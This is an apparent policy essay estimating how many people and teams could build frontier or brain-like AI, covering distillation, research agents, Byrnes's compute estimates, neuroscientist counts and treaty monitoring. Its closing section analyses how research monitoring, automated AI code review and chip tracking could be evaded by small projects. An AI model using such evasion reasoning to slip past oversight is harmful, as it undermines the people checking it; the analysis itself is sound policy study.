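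A company can also train its model to imitate a stronger rival by sending the rival's model many questions and training on the answers, a method usually called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of doing this. MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, while about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1.

Distillation works less well when the student model is much smaller than its teacher. The teacher R1 solves 79.8% of the problems on AIME, a mathematics competition. A student with 32 billion parameters solves 72.6%, one with 7 billion solves 55.5%, and one with 1.5 billion solves 28.9%. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that across a broad range of tests distillation cuts the compute a company needs several-fold, but not tenfold.

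Distillation, which trains a model on the answers of another model (the teacher), also reduces the skill a team needs, because those answers already reflect the teacher's reinforcement learning. Epoch AI thinks serious competitors will still have to do their own reinforcement learning. This is less of an obstacle for a team that only wants to match last year's model, since it can rely more on the teacher. The teacher's owner can limit distillation by keeping its best model private or selling access only to chosen customers.

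### A year behind with 30 people

Arcee, the start-up that trained Trinity Large on 2,048 chips, had only 30 staff. According to VentureBeat, the run took 33 days and cost about $20 million of the just under $50 million the company had. That is about $12 per chip per hour, so it probably covers more than chip rental. Arcee had previously worked on adapting existing models, and Interconnects lists its free tools for merging and distilling them. At least some of its staff must therefore have learned large-scale pretraining on the job.

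*Tiny startup Arcee AI built a 400B open source LLM from scratch* (Bort, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Arcee compared its model, Trinity Large, with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Z.ai's GLM-4.5. Z.ai's next model, GLM-4.6, scored 141.4 on Epoch AI's index, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score. If Arcee's comparison is fair, Trinity Large was about a year behind the leaders. It may have been further behind, because companies choose their own comparisons.

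DeepSeek came much closer with more people, including the 150 it credited with research and engineering on V3. It released R1 in January 2025, a month after OpenAI fully released o1 and four months after OpenAI showed an early version. Epoch AI guesses that o1 took ten times as much compute as R1, but warns that many claims about R1's low cost are overstated.

The two cases are consistent with N(m) rising as the model gets older, with a team of 30 about a year behind and a team of 150 a few months behind. But the teams also differ in compute and experience, and neither case shows how many other teams could have done the same. For each team like Arcee that succeeded, several others may have tried, failed and published nothing.

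### What the companies report about their agents

AI research agents, which do research or engineering with little human help, could widen the pool by doing work that now needs contributors. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Until June, agents in OpenAI's research organisation had worked fewer hours in total than people, but by mid-August they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

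Agent time is a poor measure of research, because an agent that spends eight hours on a bad idea still adds a full workday to the total. OpenAI also reports that each of its researchers is running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, but it has much more compute than it did then. The highest-level planning is still a tiny share of what the agents write. Agents did well at troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding help sessions for researchers with broken experiments.

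The agents still needed help with longer tasks. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's staff still choose the research priorities, judge the results and decide which ideas to try at scale.

Anthropic uses a scale developed by Epoch AI to measure how much of its research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that an AI at AL3 can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and at AL5 it works without a person. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. About 30,000 agents were running on the company's main internal platform at any one time, almost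 six for each of its 5,300 employees.

If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole job would take 74% of the time, making it only 1.35 times as fast. The part of a job that doesn't speed up limits the overall gain, a principle known as Amdahl's law. The real gain could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, if people spend the saved time checking what it did. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

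Staff surveys do not settle how much AI speeds up research. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI agents, criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey as evidence about risk, objecting to its sample size, framing and coarse questions. It also pointed to its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Test results are also mixed. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, notes that Anthropic's tests show faster progress since its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

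### Good engineers, poor researchers

The best independent test so far is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two research papers that were not yet published, so the agents could not look up the answers. For each question, they had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra money for chips to find an answer and write a paper good enough for NeurIPS. A researcher who had co-written the original paper, and so knew the question well, then reviewed the result as if for the conference.

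The agents did all the engineering. They rented and repaired machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The researchers fixed a bug in the software that ran the agents, gave them an extra day and asked for a clearer rewrite. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

Both reviewers rejected the papers, one scoring them 2 out of 6 and the other 1. NeurIPS rejects most papers, but these scores were at the bottom of the scale. The agents had proposed ideas much like the original authors' but dropped them after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent.

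The agents also handled criticism badly. The researchers provided an AI reviewer, which raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have changed the method. A second test on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, produced nearly all the same failures.

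The study covers only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and may have favored the approach they would have taken themselves. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the study with newer models, which could do better. Their most important caveat is that nobody knows how much frontier development depends on open-ended research rather than on improving a known score.

Agents are much better at improving a known score. In an Anthropic experiment on using a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one, nine agents closed 97% of a performance gap for about $18,000, while two human researchers closed 23% in a similar time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes another such task, CORE-Bench, in which an AI gets the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Success rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months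 later. Rerunning someone's code is easier than training a large model from a written description, but it is part of reproducing published work.

Agents should therefore widen the pool of people who can reach a fixed level of capability sooner than the pool who can build at the frontier. Someone trying to match an old model has a published method and a known score to aim for, so the agents need to supply only engineering. A leader at the frontier has to choose among ideas that nobody has tested at scale, which is similar to the work Opus 4.8 did badly.

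### More projects or scarcer judgement

Agents could make more frontier projects possible if one leader could use them to do the work of a team. A leader with a hundred agents and three colleagues might avoid much of the interference that Luan expects in a bigger team. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described a future in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or 100,000.

How far this goes depends on what is in short supply. If there are L leaders, C contributors and K units of compute in the world, and each project needs l, c and k of them, the largest possible number of projects is:

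P = min(L/l, C/c, K/k)

Suppose a project needs 10 leaders and 50 contributors, and there is enough compute for 12 projects. Luan's 150 leaders could staff 15 projects, but the 500 contributors could staff only 10, so P is 10. If agents cut the number of contributors needed per project to 10, the contributors could staff 50 projects, but P would rise only to 12 because compute is limited. P would still be 12 if agents also cut the number of leaders needed. Raising it further would take more chips or an algorithm that needed far fewer of them. Projects aiming for a level that the frontier passed a year or two ago need much less compute, so reducing the number of contributors needed makes a bigger difference to P.

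Agents could also have the opposite effect, by making judgement and access to the best models the scarce inputs. If everyone has cheap engineering, a company gains most from the people who know which experiments to run, and the pay gap between them and everyone else could grow. Access is also expensive. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day at public prices, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. At that rate, Arcee's 30 staff would use $4.5 million a year, more than a fifth of the cost of Trinity Large.

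Frontier companies can also use their own models before anyone else can buy them. IFP warns that faster automation could widen the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it sells. Epoch AI expects the companies with the most compute to run more of the best AIs on their own research, which could increase their lead even if their share of compute stayed the same.

Data on ordinary programming give some support both to the view that agents widen the pool and to the view that expertise still matters. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent. Among sessions that produced code, 34% of those by people in software jobs had a verified success, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. Novices at the task succeeded in 15% of sessions, and intermediate users and above in 28–33%. That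 suggests a moderately skilled person can get most of the benefit. But users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and experts got about five times as much written output from each instruction as novices did. Claude itself graded the users' expertise and the outcomes, and few of these sessions can have involved training a frontier model.

A direct test of whether agents widen the pool would give the same agents and compute to three groups: leaders, contributors and reproducers. Two more groups, one of leaders and one of reproducers, would work without agents. Experts would grade the results without knowing which group produced them. If agents narrowed the gap between leaders and reproducers, they would be widening the pool, but if leaders gained more, judgement would be getting scarcer. The questions would have to be open-ended, because a task with a known score would favour the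 agents.

The companies could publish useful evidence without running an experiment. OpenAI reports how often people intervene in its agents' work, but not who those people are. If a few senior researchers made most of the corrections on long tasks, that would suggest that good judgement is scarce. The skill would seem to be spreading if new recruits could make the corrections just as well. Companies could also publish how long they use each model internally before selling it, which would show whether access was becoming more unequal.

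Outsiders can track the size of the teams that train strong models and how far those models lag behind the leaders. If a 30-person team with Arcee's budget and no former frontier staff trained a model six months behind the leaders instead of twelve, that would be good evidence that agents or better published methods had widened the pool. The open models' average lag has risen from three months to four, which is evidence against a wider pool, but the rise is too small to mean much, and a shortage of chips could have caused it just as easily as a shortage of judgement.

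## How brain-like algorithms would bring in neuroscientists

Published methods and AI agents make it easier to reach an old level of capability, but doing so still takes chips. A new kind of algorithm might remove most of that need. Steven Byrnes makes the fullest argument that such an algorithm exists. *Steve Byrnes*, a profile by Astera, the research institute where he works, describes him as a Boston-area physicist who works on the safety of future AI, mostly through neuroscience and algorithms.

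In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes predicts that someone will eventually build brain-like AGI, a general AI whose learning algorithms work on the same principles as the human brain's. He expects it to need so little compute that tens of thousands of actors around the world could train a superintelligence from scratch. Some of the people who might find the algorithm are neuroscientists, and counts of frontier AI builders based on model credits or AI company staff mostly leave them out.

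### The brain as proof that a better algorithm exists

Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells in a similar arrangement. He thinks the whole cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm, which starts out random and learns everything from vision to mathematics. He also argues that the instructions for the brain have to fit in the genome, which is small, and that not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people went on to invent farming, computers and rockets without any change in brain design.

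He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that language models don't have it. In his view, they get their abilities almost entirely by imitating human text, so they quickly reach the limits of what people have written and don't get much further. A brain has to work things out. For example, children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as deaf children did with Nicaraguan Sign Language. His test for AGI is whether an AI could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help.

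One objection is that someone would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. Byrnes concedes that technologies with huge profit potential rarely arrive many years after they become possible, though he offers a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases. He also concedes that neuroscientists have dozens of contradictory theories about what the layers of the cortex do, and that the simulations built on them are toys. The brain is good evidence that an efficient general learner can exist, but much weaker evidence that anyone is close to finding one, because even a short set of instructions can be very hard to guess. Byrnes thinks the new approach is "probably 5 to 25 years" away but adds that nobody knows.

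### How much compute a brain-like AI might need

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes started from a report by Joe Carlsmith, who estimated that 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross the brain's synapses (connections between neurons) every second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 operations per signal, which puts the brain between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. Byrnes prefers the lower figures for the number of synapses, their firing rate and the work done per signal, and he gets at most 10¹⁴ operations a second. The Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, can do 8.3 × 10¹³.

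Byrnes thinks even this is generous, because a chip does not have to imitate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying them. He guesses that understanding the brain's algorithm, instead of simulating its cells, would cut the computation needed by a factor of about 100, but says he isn't justifying the number.

In January 2023, Byrnes gave a 75% chance that, a few years after people learned how to build human-level AI, one high-end gaming PC would be enough to run it at human speed. By "human-level" he meant as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. The median forecast of the 108 people then answering a similar question on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, about as many as 3,600 gaming cards can do. Byrnes suspects that many of them assumed there would be no important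 new algorithms.

Memory is a weaker part of Byrnes's case. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, and storing a byte for each would take 100 terabytes, or about 4,000 RTX 4090 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each. Byrnes argued that an adult brain holds no more than about 10 gigabytes of information. In June 2024 he raised the limit to about 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised 9,000 books. That much information could fill more than four of the cards, but he kept his headline probabilities.

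Those figures are for running an AI that already exists. For training, Byrnes reasons that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of the engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, extrapolating from language models, had put the same ratio for AI at several hundred million. Byrnes has no good explanation for the difference. It matters a great deal because somebody who can afford to run such an AI can also afford to train it only if the ratio is low.

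Twenty years at 10¹⁴ operations a second comes to 6.3 × 10²² operations, about 1/300 of what GPT-4 took. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses a thousandth of the compute that companies were using for language models in 2022, on something like a single gaming card. These two guesses are not quite consistent, because a thousandth of GPT-4's compute would take an RTX 4090 more than seven years. A single card would be practical only if the algorithm needed a tenth of that or less. In a footnote, he says he actually expects researchers to use ten H100s, Nvidia data-centre chips that each do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the reduced precision common in training. These would finish in a little over three weeks, close to the "couple weeks" he predicts.

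### Two objections and what they would cost

Jacob Cannell, who has made his own estimates of the compute AGI will need, told Byrnes that training would take about 1,000 chips instead of one, because of memory. As Byrnes summarises Cannell's view, a brain can store its knowledge compactly or use it with few operations, but not both. Byrnes answers that GPT-3, which stores its knowledge compactly, seems to do about ten times as much thinking per operation as the brain's language areas. That comparison depends on how one matches a pass through GPT-3 with a human thought. Byrnes lowered his probabilities a little after reading Cannell's criticism.

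The second objection comes from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied beneath *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects early versions of the new algorithm to be inefficient. They might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top human experts, so they would appear first on very large clusters. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone with a much bigger cluster would have trained a system that automates large parts of AI research.

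The table gives a cost for each view. Andrej Karpathy trained nanochat, a small model as good as OpenAI's old GPT-2, in three hours on eight H100s for $73, a figure Byrnes quotes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). That is about $3 per chip per hour. The table's costs assume the chips run at full speed, which they never do in practice, so a real bill might be two or three times as high.

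| Assumption | Whose | Compute or chips | Rent for one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousandth of GPT-4's compute | Byrnes, 2025 | 2 × 10²² operations | $17,000 |
| Twenty years of a brain at 10¹⁴ operations a second | Calculated from Byrnes, 2023 | 6.3 × 10²² operations | $53,000 |
| Memory requires 1,000 chips, here for two weeks | Cannell | 336,000 chip-hours | $1 million |
| 1,000 times a human lifetime | Greenblatt | 6.3 × 10²⁵ operations | $53 million |

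A doctoral student with a modest grant could pay for either of the first two runs, and a start-up or a well-funded institute could pay for the third. The last would cost more than all the money Arcee had when it trained Trinity Large, so the first brain-like AGIs would come mostly from the companies that build frontier models today.

Greenblatt estimates that DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times as much compute to become strongly superhuman at Go as it needed to match a skilled human player. If other skills worked the same way and a $53,000 run produced a good engineer, a run costing $1.6 million to $16 million would produce something far better than any engineer. But Go is only one game, and Greenblatt expects general AI to improve less than AlphaZero did with each tenfold increase in compute.

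### From a first striking result to superintelligence

Byrnes expects most of the work to come before the new approach impresses anyone. Once it is doing something clearly relevant to AGI, he thinks that perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research would take it the rest of the way to superintelligence. The 150 people whom DeepSeek credited with research and engineering on V3 could do 30 person-years of work in about ten weeks. Byrnes notes that *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario based on language models, puts the gap at millions of person-years.

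He argues that a language model becomes useful quickly because it copies what people know, but then has a long way to go to reach superintelligence. A brain-like system would start from nothing, as AlphaZero did when it taught itself chess and Go, and any obstacle that could keep it from becoming superintelligent would already have kept it from using language or doing useful intellectual work. Once it could do those things, he thinks, developers could add more neurons and more speed, or run many copies. If they got stuck, they could consult some 100,000 papers on how the brain works, which would suddenly become easy to interpret. He expects the system to go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligent in two years at most, and wouldn't rule out this happening within a single training run.

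Greenblatt finds this unconvincing. He says a 30-page guide could explain the core of today's language models, yet it took many years of research to make them as good as they are. People could also combine the new algorithm with language models, or train it partly by imitation, to get useful but weaker systems earlier. The move to the new approach would then be more gradual, and the companies with the best language models would have a head start.

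In February 2026 Byrnes used the history of language models to defend his view. He estimates that, apart from the Transformer, better learning algorithms have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. He attributes much of the rest of the progress to better data and to engineering that keeps larger and faster clusters fully used. He breaks down nanochat's 600-fold saving over GPT-2 into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from other optimisations and 8× from better data. If researchers usually get close to the best possible efficiency soon after they adopt an approach, the same should happen with brain-like AGI. In a note added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026, he writes that most later gains in language models came from their reliance on data and compute, which he expects a brain-like system to need much less.

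The disagreement is then mainly about how inefficient the first good version would be. If it were ten times less efficient than the brain, a run would cost about half a million dollars, and if it were 1,000 times less efficient, $53 million. Byrnes's evidence favours the smaller gap, but only slightly. He says he has no experience training language models and that the analogy is not strong evidence either way. Language models also had thousands of well-paid people looking for ways to cut costs, while an obscure approach would have few.

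### Before and after the discovery

The people who matter before the discovery are those who might find the algorithm, and they need ideas more than money. Byrnes thinks that progress depends on researchers who experiment with small "toy" models and publish the results. Each searcher's chance of success is tiny, but the number of searchers affects how soon the discovery comes. If n people each have an independent chance h of finding the algorithm in any year, the average wait is:

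T = 1 / (n × h)

Suppose there are 500 searchers and the average wait is 15 years, the middle of Byrnes's range. Then each searcher has about a 1 in 7,500 chance of success each year. A thousand searchers of equal ability would cut the average wait to seven and a half years. But real searchers read one another's papers and follow the same trends, so their chances are not independent. The next 500 would also probably be less promising than the first.

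Once a brain-like algorithm is published, original insight would hardly matter. Anyone who can understand the paper, write or download the code and keep a training run going on a few chips could build the AI. Someone who counts as a reproducer of today's models could do what only a leader can do now, without directing a large team or winning a budget.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 30,000 people have the skill to train a model from published instructions, and that one in a hundred can raise the $20 million Arcee spent. Then 300 people have both the skill and the money. If the run costs $17,000 and nine in ten can raise that, 27,000 people have both, 90 times as many, without anyone gaining new skills. Chips would no longer limit the number of projects either. The 10,500 chips Reflection used for reinforcement learning could support 1,050 projects of ten chips each. Byrnes cites an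 estimate that 130,000 RTX 4090s had been sold by early 2023, apparently mostly to individuals.

If the discoverers kept their method secret, the pool of people who could build the AI would stay as small as their team until someone left or leaked the method. Byrnes doubts that secrecy would help for long. He thinks a group far ahead of the others could use its lead to go slowly and test more, but would gain months at best. Even if training were expensive, he expects copies of a trained model to leak eventually, and adapting a leaked model takes much less compute than training one.

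Even with cheap training, a company with a data centre could always run a bigger or faster version of the same AI than someone with ten chips. But a small group whose AI could design a pandemic would be dangerous even if a large company were far ahead. Byrnes doubts that the large company would use its lead to protect everyone else.

### How many neuroscientists there are

The largest regular gathering of neuroscientists is the annual meeting of the Society for Neuroscience (SfN), an American organisation. According to SfN, 21,093 people attended in 2025, in person or online, and 27% came from outside the United States. Students were the largest category of members, at 43%.

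If the student share applies to everyone who attended, about 9,000 were students. If most of them were working towards a six-year doctorate, roughly 1,500 would finish each year. The world total must be higher, because many students in Europe and Asia never attend a meeting in San Diego.

Attendance also gives a rough estimate of how many neuroscientists are active worldwide. About 15,400 attendees came from the United States. If a third of American neuroscientists attend in any one year, the country has about 46,000, and if that is a third of the world's total, the world has about 140,000. Both fractions are guesses.

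A second estimate gives a similar result. SelectScience's event listing *Neuroscience 2025* claims that nearly half a million neuroscientists have presented work at the society's meetings, which began in 1971. That is about 9,000 new presenters a year, so if they stay in research for ten years on average, about 90,000 are active at once. The listing is promotional, and its figure may count some people more than once. The early meetings were also much smaller, so the number of new presenters is probably above 9,000 a year now. Together, the two estimates suggest around 100,000 active neuroscientists, though half or double that number would be believable.

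Most of these people could not build an AI. Many study single molecules, diseases or animal behaviour. The relevant ones write mathematical models of how brains learn and compute, and they have their own, much smaller conferences, of which COSYNE is the best known. If about 1,000 people attend it in a typical year (a rough assumption, not an official count) and they make up a fifth of the field, there are about 5,000 computational neuroscientists, or 5% of the total.

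### From neuroscientists to builders

The next table narrows the total in three steps. All the shares are assumptions, so the results are calculations, not survey findings.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active neuroscientists | 50,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Share who model learning or computation | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| People left | 1,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Share of those who can write and train such models | 30% | 50% | 70% |
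| People left | 300 | 2,500 | 14,000 |
| Share of those who would want to | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| People left | 15 | 500 | 7,000 |

The high result is almost 470 times the low one, but all four assumptions are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a more reasonable range for the last line is about 80 to 2,000. The share of people willing to take part adds the most uncertainty and could also change fastest. A published algorithm that clearly worked would change many minds within weeks, so after publication the better figure is the number of people able to do the work, which is 2,500 in the middle case.

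Before publication, the last line is closer to what matters, but intentions can mislead here too. Byrnes says almost everyone he can think of who is trying to replace language models with something more powerful presents the work as good for safety, using words like "controllability" and "robustness". He thinks they are sincere but mistaken. Someone who said in a survey that they would never help build a superintelligence might still do research that leads to one.

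Neuroscientists would be a small part of the pool after publication. NeurIPS 2025 alone had 25,677 authors, most of whom write and train models as part of their work. Adding 2,500 neuroscientists would raise that number by at most a tenth, and by less in practice because some computational neuroscientists already publish there. Even in the high case, machine-learning researchers would outnumber neuroscientists by almost two to one.

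Byrnes gives no calculation for his "tens of thousands" of actors, but these figures allow a rough check. If each actor is one person, the conference authors and neuroscientists together number about 28,000, which fits his estimate. If each actor is a team of three, they make up about 9,400 teams, slightly too few. He could still be right in that case, because millions of people have taken an online machine learning course, and some of them might be able to use the published code.

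### Movement between the fields

People have moved between neuroscience and AI for a long time. Demis Hassabis earned a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience before he co-founded DeepMind. Aran Nayebi went the other way, according to an interview in The Transmitter (2025). He studied mathematics and cognitive science at Stanford and earned a master's degree in AI before turning to neuroscience. The neuroscientist Bill Newsome had told him that the field needed more people with a mathematical background. A count of neuroscientists who can write and train models therefore includes some who learned to do so in computer science departments.

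Seth Herd's case is closer to what Byrnes has in mind. Herd studied computational theories of vision, memory and decision-making from his doctorate in 2006 until the end of 2022, then left to work on AI safety with funding from the Astera Institute. He says he had become increasingly worried about how people might use the research to build AGI, and reluctant to publish his best ideas. If the neuroscientists who take brain-like AGI most seriously hold back their ideas, the discovery may take longer, and it may be more likely to come from someone who has thought less about the danger.

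American neuroscientists also have a new reason to look for other work. SfN's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes sweeping suspensions of federal funding at some universities and the loss of thousands of staff at the government agencies that support science. Neither of these shows how many researchers have left, or whether those who did went into AI. AI companies want the skills of computational neuroscientists who lose grants, but would mostly put them to work on language models, leaving fewer people looking for the brain's algorithm.

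The groups looking for brain-like algorithms have had much less money than the companies that train language models. Jeff Hawkins founded Numenta in 2005 to develop AI from a theory of the cortex, and the Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of the company, continues that work. Dileep George, a co-founder of Numenta, later started Vicarious, most of which Alphabet bought in 2022. Astera supports both Byrnes and Herd, but for their work on safety.

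Larger sums have gone to start-ups that reject part of the current approach without trying to copy the brain, such as AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence. Ineffable plans to build on game-playing programs, and Byrnes uses one such program, AlphaZero, as a comparison. If such a company found the kind of algorithm Byrnes describes, its staff would be mostly machine-learning researchers, and it could choose not to publish.

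### The case for machine-learning engineers

Many people in AI think language models will reach AGI first. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* reports that after a period of scepticism in 2025, many experts began in early 2026 to predict an imminent intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. Byrnes wrote in 2025 that language models would never become superintelligent and that people would find this out quite soon. He compared their role in research to that of a search engine or programming tool.

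That comparison looks worse now that agents at OpenAI work more hours than its researchers do. But agents wrote poor papers for Kirgis and colleagues, which supports him so far, since finding a new learning algorithm is about as open-ended as research gets.

If agents became good enough to find the brain's algorithm themselves, only the few companies with the best agents would be in a position to discover it, and neuroscientists would hardly matter. Byrnes considers this unlikely and says he isn't sure it would change much. The algorithm would take just as little compute to run, so the same number of people could use it after publication.

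The record of brain-inspired AI is another reason for doubt. Research on the visual cortex partly inspired the layout of convolutional networks, which dominated image recognition in the 2010s, but the Transformer did not come from neuroscience, and none of the leading language models came from a group that set out to copy the brain. Byrnes can reply that nobody has yet understood the cortex well enough to copy it, and that an approach based on the right theory would look useless until shortly before it worked. This is consistent with the evidence, but it also means another ten years of disappointing results would not count against his view, and most companies would rather invest in a method that already earns money.

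Even if Byrnes is right about the algorithm, machine-learning engineers would probably do most of the building. He expects researchers to spend a few months making the algorithm faster and splitting it across chips before anyone starts a long training run, which is ordinary work for people who train language models. If Greenblatt is right that the first versions would need a large cluster, the work would require people who can keep thousands of chips running, and very few neuroscientists have done that. A company that wanted to know how the brain solves a particular problem could hire a few specialists or have a language model search the 100,000 papers.

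Building brain-like AI would require some neuroscientists who are not in the funnel. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes Byrnes's division of the brain into a part that learns from experience and a mostly hardwired part that steers it by setting goals, priorities and reward signals. Someone who copied only the learning part would have to choose what to reward, and a bad choice could produce a very capable AI with goals that nobody intended. The people who know most about the steering part are often experimentalists who study hunger, fear or social behaviour in animals. Few of them write learning algorithms, so they are excluded at the funnel's first step.

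## Whether a pool of this size could be monitored

Governments could try to monitor the people who build frontier AI as well as the chips they use. The most detailed plans for monitoring people build on the MIRI treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, under which countries would ban some AI research and allow other research only under supervision. Article IX covers how countries would check that researchers were complying. Aaron Scher's later paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, describes 28 ways of checking but leaves open which research a treaty should ban.

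Any monitoring scheme would have to decide whom to watch, keep the list current, watch the people on it, judge which warning signs are real, and respond to them.

### Deciding who is on the list

Article IX would cover people who used to do the research the treaty restricts and people who now work in "adjacent areas". Former frontier staff are easier to find, because company payrolls would identify most of them. Model credits and conference papers would add others, but inspectors would mistake some people for researchers with the same name. Those mistakes would waste inspectors' time and could frighten people who had done nothing.

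"Adjacent areas" could include almost everyone in machine learning. Scher uses a narrower test in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, calling people and organisations "high-risk" if they are relatively likely to do restricted research that matters, either because their lawful work resembles it or because they have the expertise and resources. OpenAI and Anthropic would qualify. A hospital researcher who trains a standard network to read X-rays probably wouldn't, because the draft treaty explicitly encourages medical uses of AI. But somebody would have to decide thousands of harder cases.

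The list would also have to change with the technology. Scher and colleagues want the treaty to be able to cover brain-inspired AI, the mapping of connections in the brain, and other approaches if they seem likely to lead to superintelligence. Computational neuroscientists would then belong on the list, although few of them have worked for an AI company. The main companies in the chip industry employ about a million people, and Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring those companies rather than individuals, since a few people could not make advanced chips on their own. Monitoring companies rather than individuals works for frontier AI only as long as training it takes a large organisation.

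Scher considers three kinds of violator: a state with a secret project, an established company that mostly obeys the law, and rogue academics or poorly funded groups. A list of names is most useful against companies, because a state that hides a project would also hide who works on it, and an academic with an unfashionable idea might not be on any list.

### Keeping the list current

The published draft would track where people on the list work. Another version, Article IX on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, would also track their "whereabouts". That is a much bigger demand. An employer can report a resignation on a form, but a government needs travel records, phone data or regular check-ins to know where someone is.

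Even tracking jobs would take steady work. If a fifth of the people on a list of 5,000 changed employer in a year, the agency would have 1,000 changes to record, about four every working day. A fifth is plausible, given that OpenAI had kept only about two-thirds of the people it hired over two years. Most of these moves would be from one known company to another. The difficult cases would be people who retired early, took a year off or joined a start-up that hadn't announced what it was making. People commonly do these things for innocent reasons, but any of them would be good cover for joining a secret project.

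New people would arrive quickly too. One investor estimated that half of Anthropic's staff had been there for nine months or less, so a list drawn up in January would be badly out of date by the autumn. The agency would also need a rule for taking people off the list. Someone who left pretraining work last month still knows how to do it, but in five years that knowledge may be of little use.

### Watching people and what they run

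Article IX proposes interviews, tracking of employment, and auditors inside selected organisations. American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews, possibly with someone from the researcher's own country present to prevent misconduct. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit. Interviews should work fairly well on nervous people acting alone. They would work less well on someone in a secret state project, because the state would have coached them and the observer might work for the same government.

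The auditors would resemble the inspectors the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at every American nuclear plant since 1978, now two at each. Two auditors at Anthropic would have to keep up with 5,300 employees and about 30,000 AI agents. Scher therefore ranks automated code review above auditors. An AI would read all the code, experiment logs and research documents at a high-risk organisation and tell inspectors only what concerned the treaty, such as a new training algorithm in a program. Inspectors would still have to be sure that the organisation had submitted everything and that nobody could trick the AI.

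Scher puts whistleblowers first among ways to find secret projects. He suggests copying an American programme that gives people who report financial fraud 10–30% of the money the government collects. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Whistleblowing works much better against large projects. If each member of a secret project had an independent 2% chance of reporting it in any year, a project with 150 people would have a 95% chance of being exposed within a year, and one with ten people would have an 18% chance. DeepSeek credited 150 people with research and engineering on V3.

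Small projects are hard to detect through their chips as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a study by Peter Barnett, also of MIRI, which found that about half of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had been developed with less computing power than eight H100s. Scher calls clusters that small "effectively undetectable". Nobody would look for them under the draft treaty, because it allows anyone to keep up to 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored data centres. A group could therefore legally own twice the study's eight-H100 threshold, although using the chips for banned research would be a crime.

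Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so violators would eventually want a big cluster to test theirs. Inspectors would be watching those clusters and could check each training run for unpublished methods. With today's kind of AI, monitoring chips can catch much of the later work, so monitoring people matters most for the early experiments.

With brain-like AI, there might be no later stage for monitors to catch. If Byrnes's 2025 guess of about 2 × 10²² operations is right, 16 H100s would finish the training in about 15 days at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. Their draft agreement would require official approval for the run, because it would exceed 10²² operations, but no inspector would be watching the machines. They accept that the agreement wouldn't hold up if such an approach succeeded.

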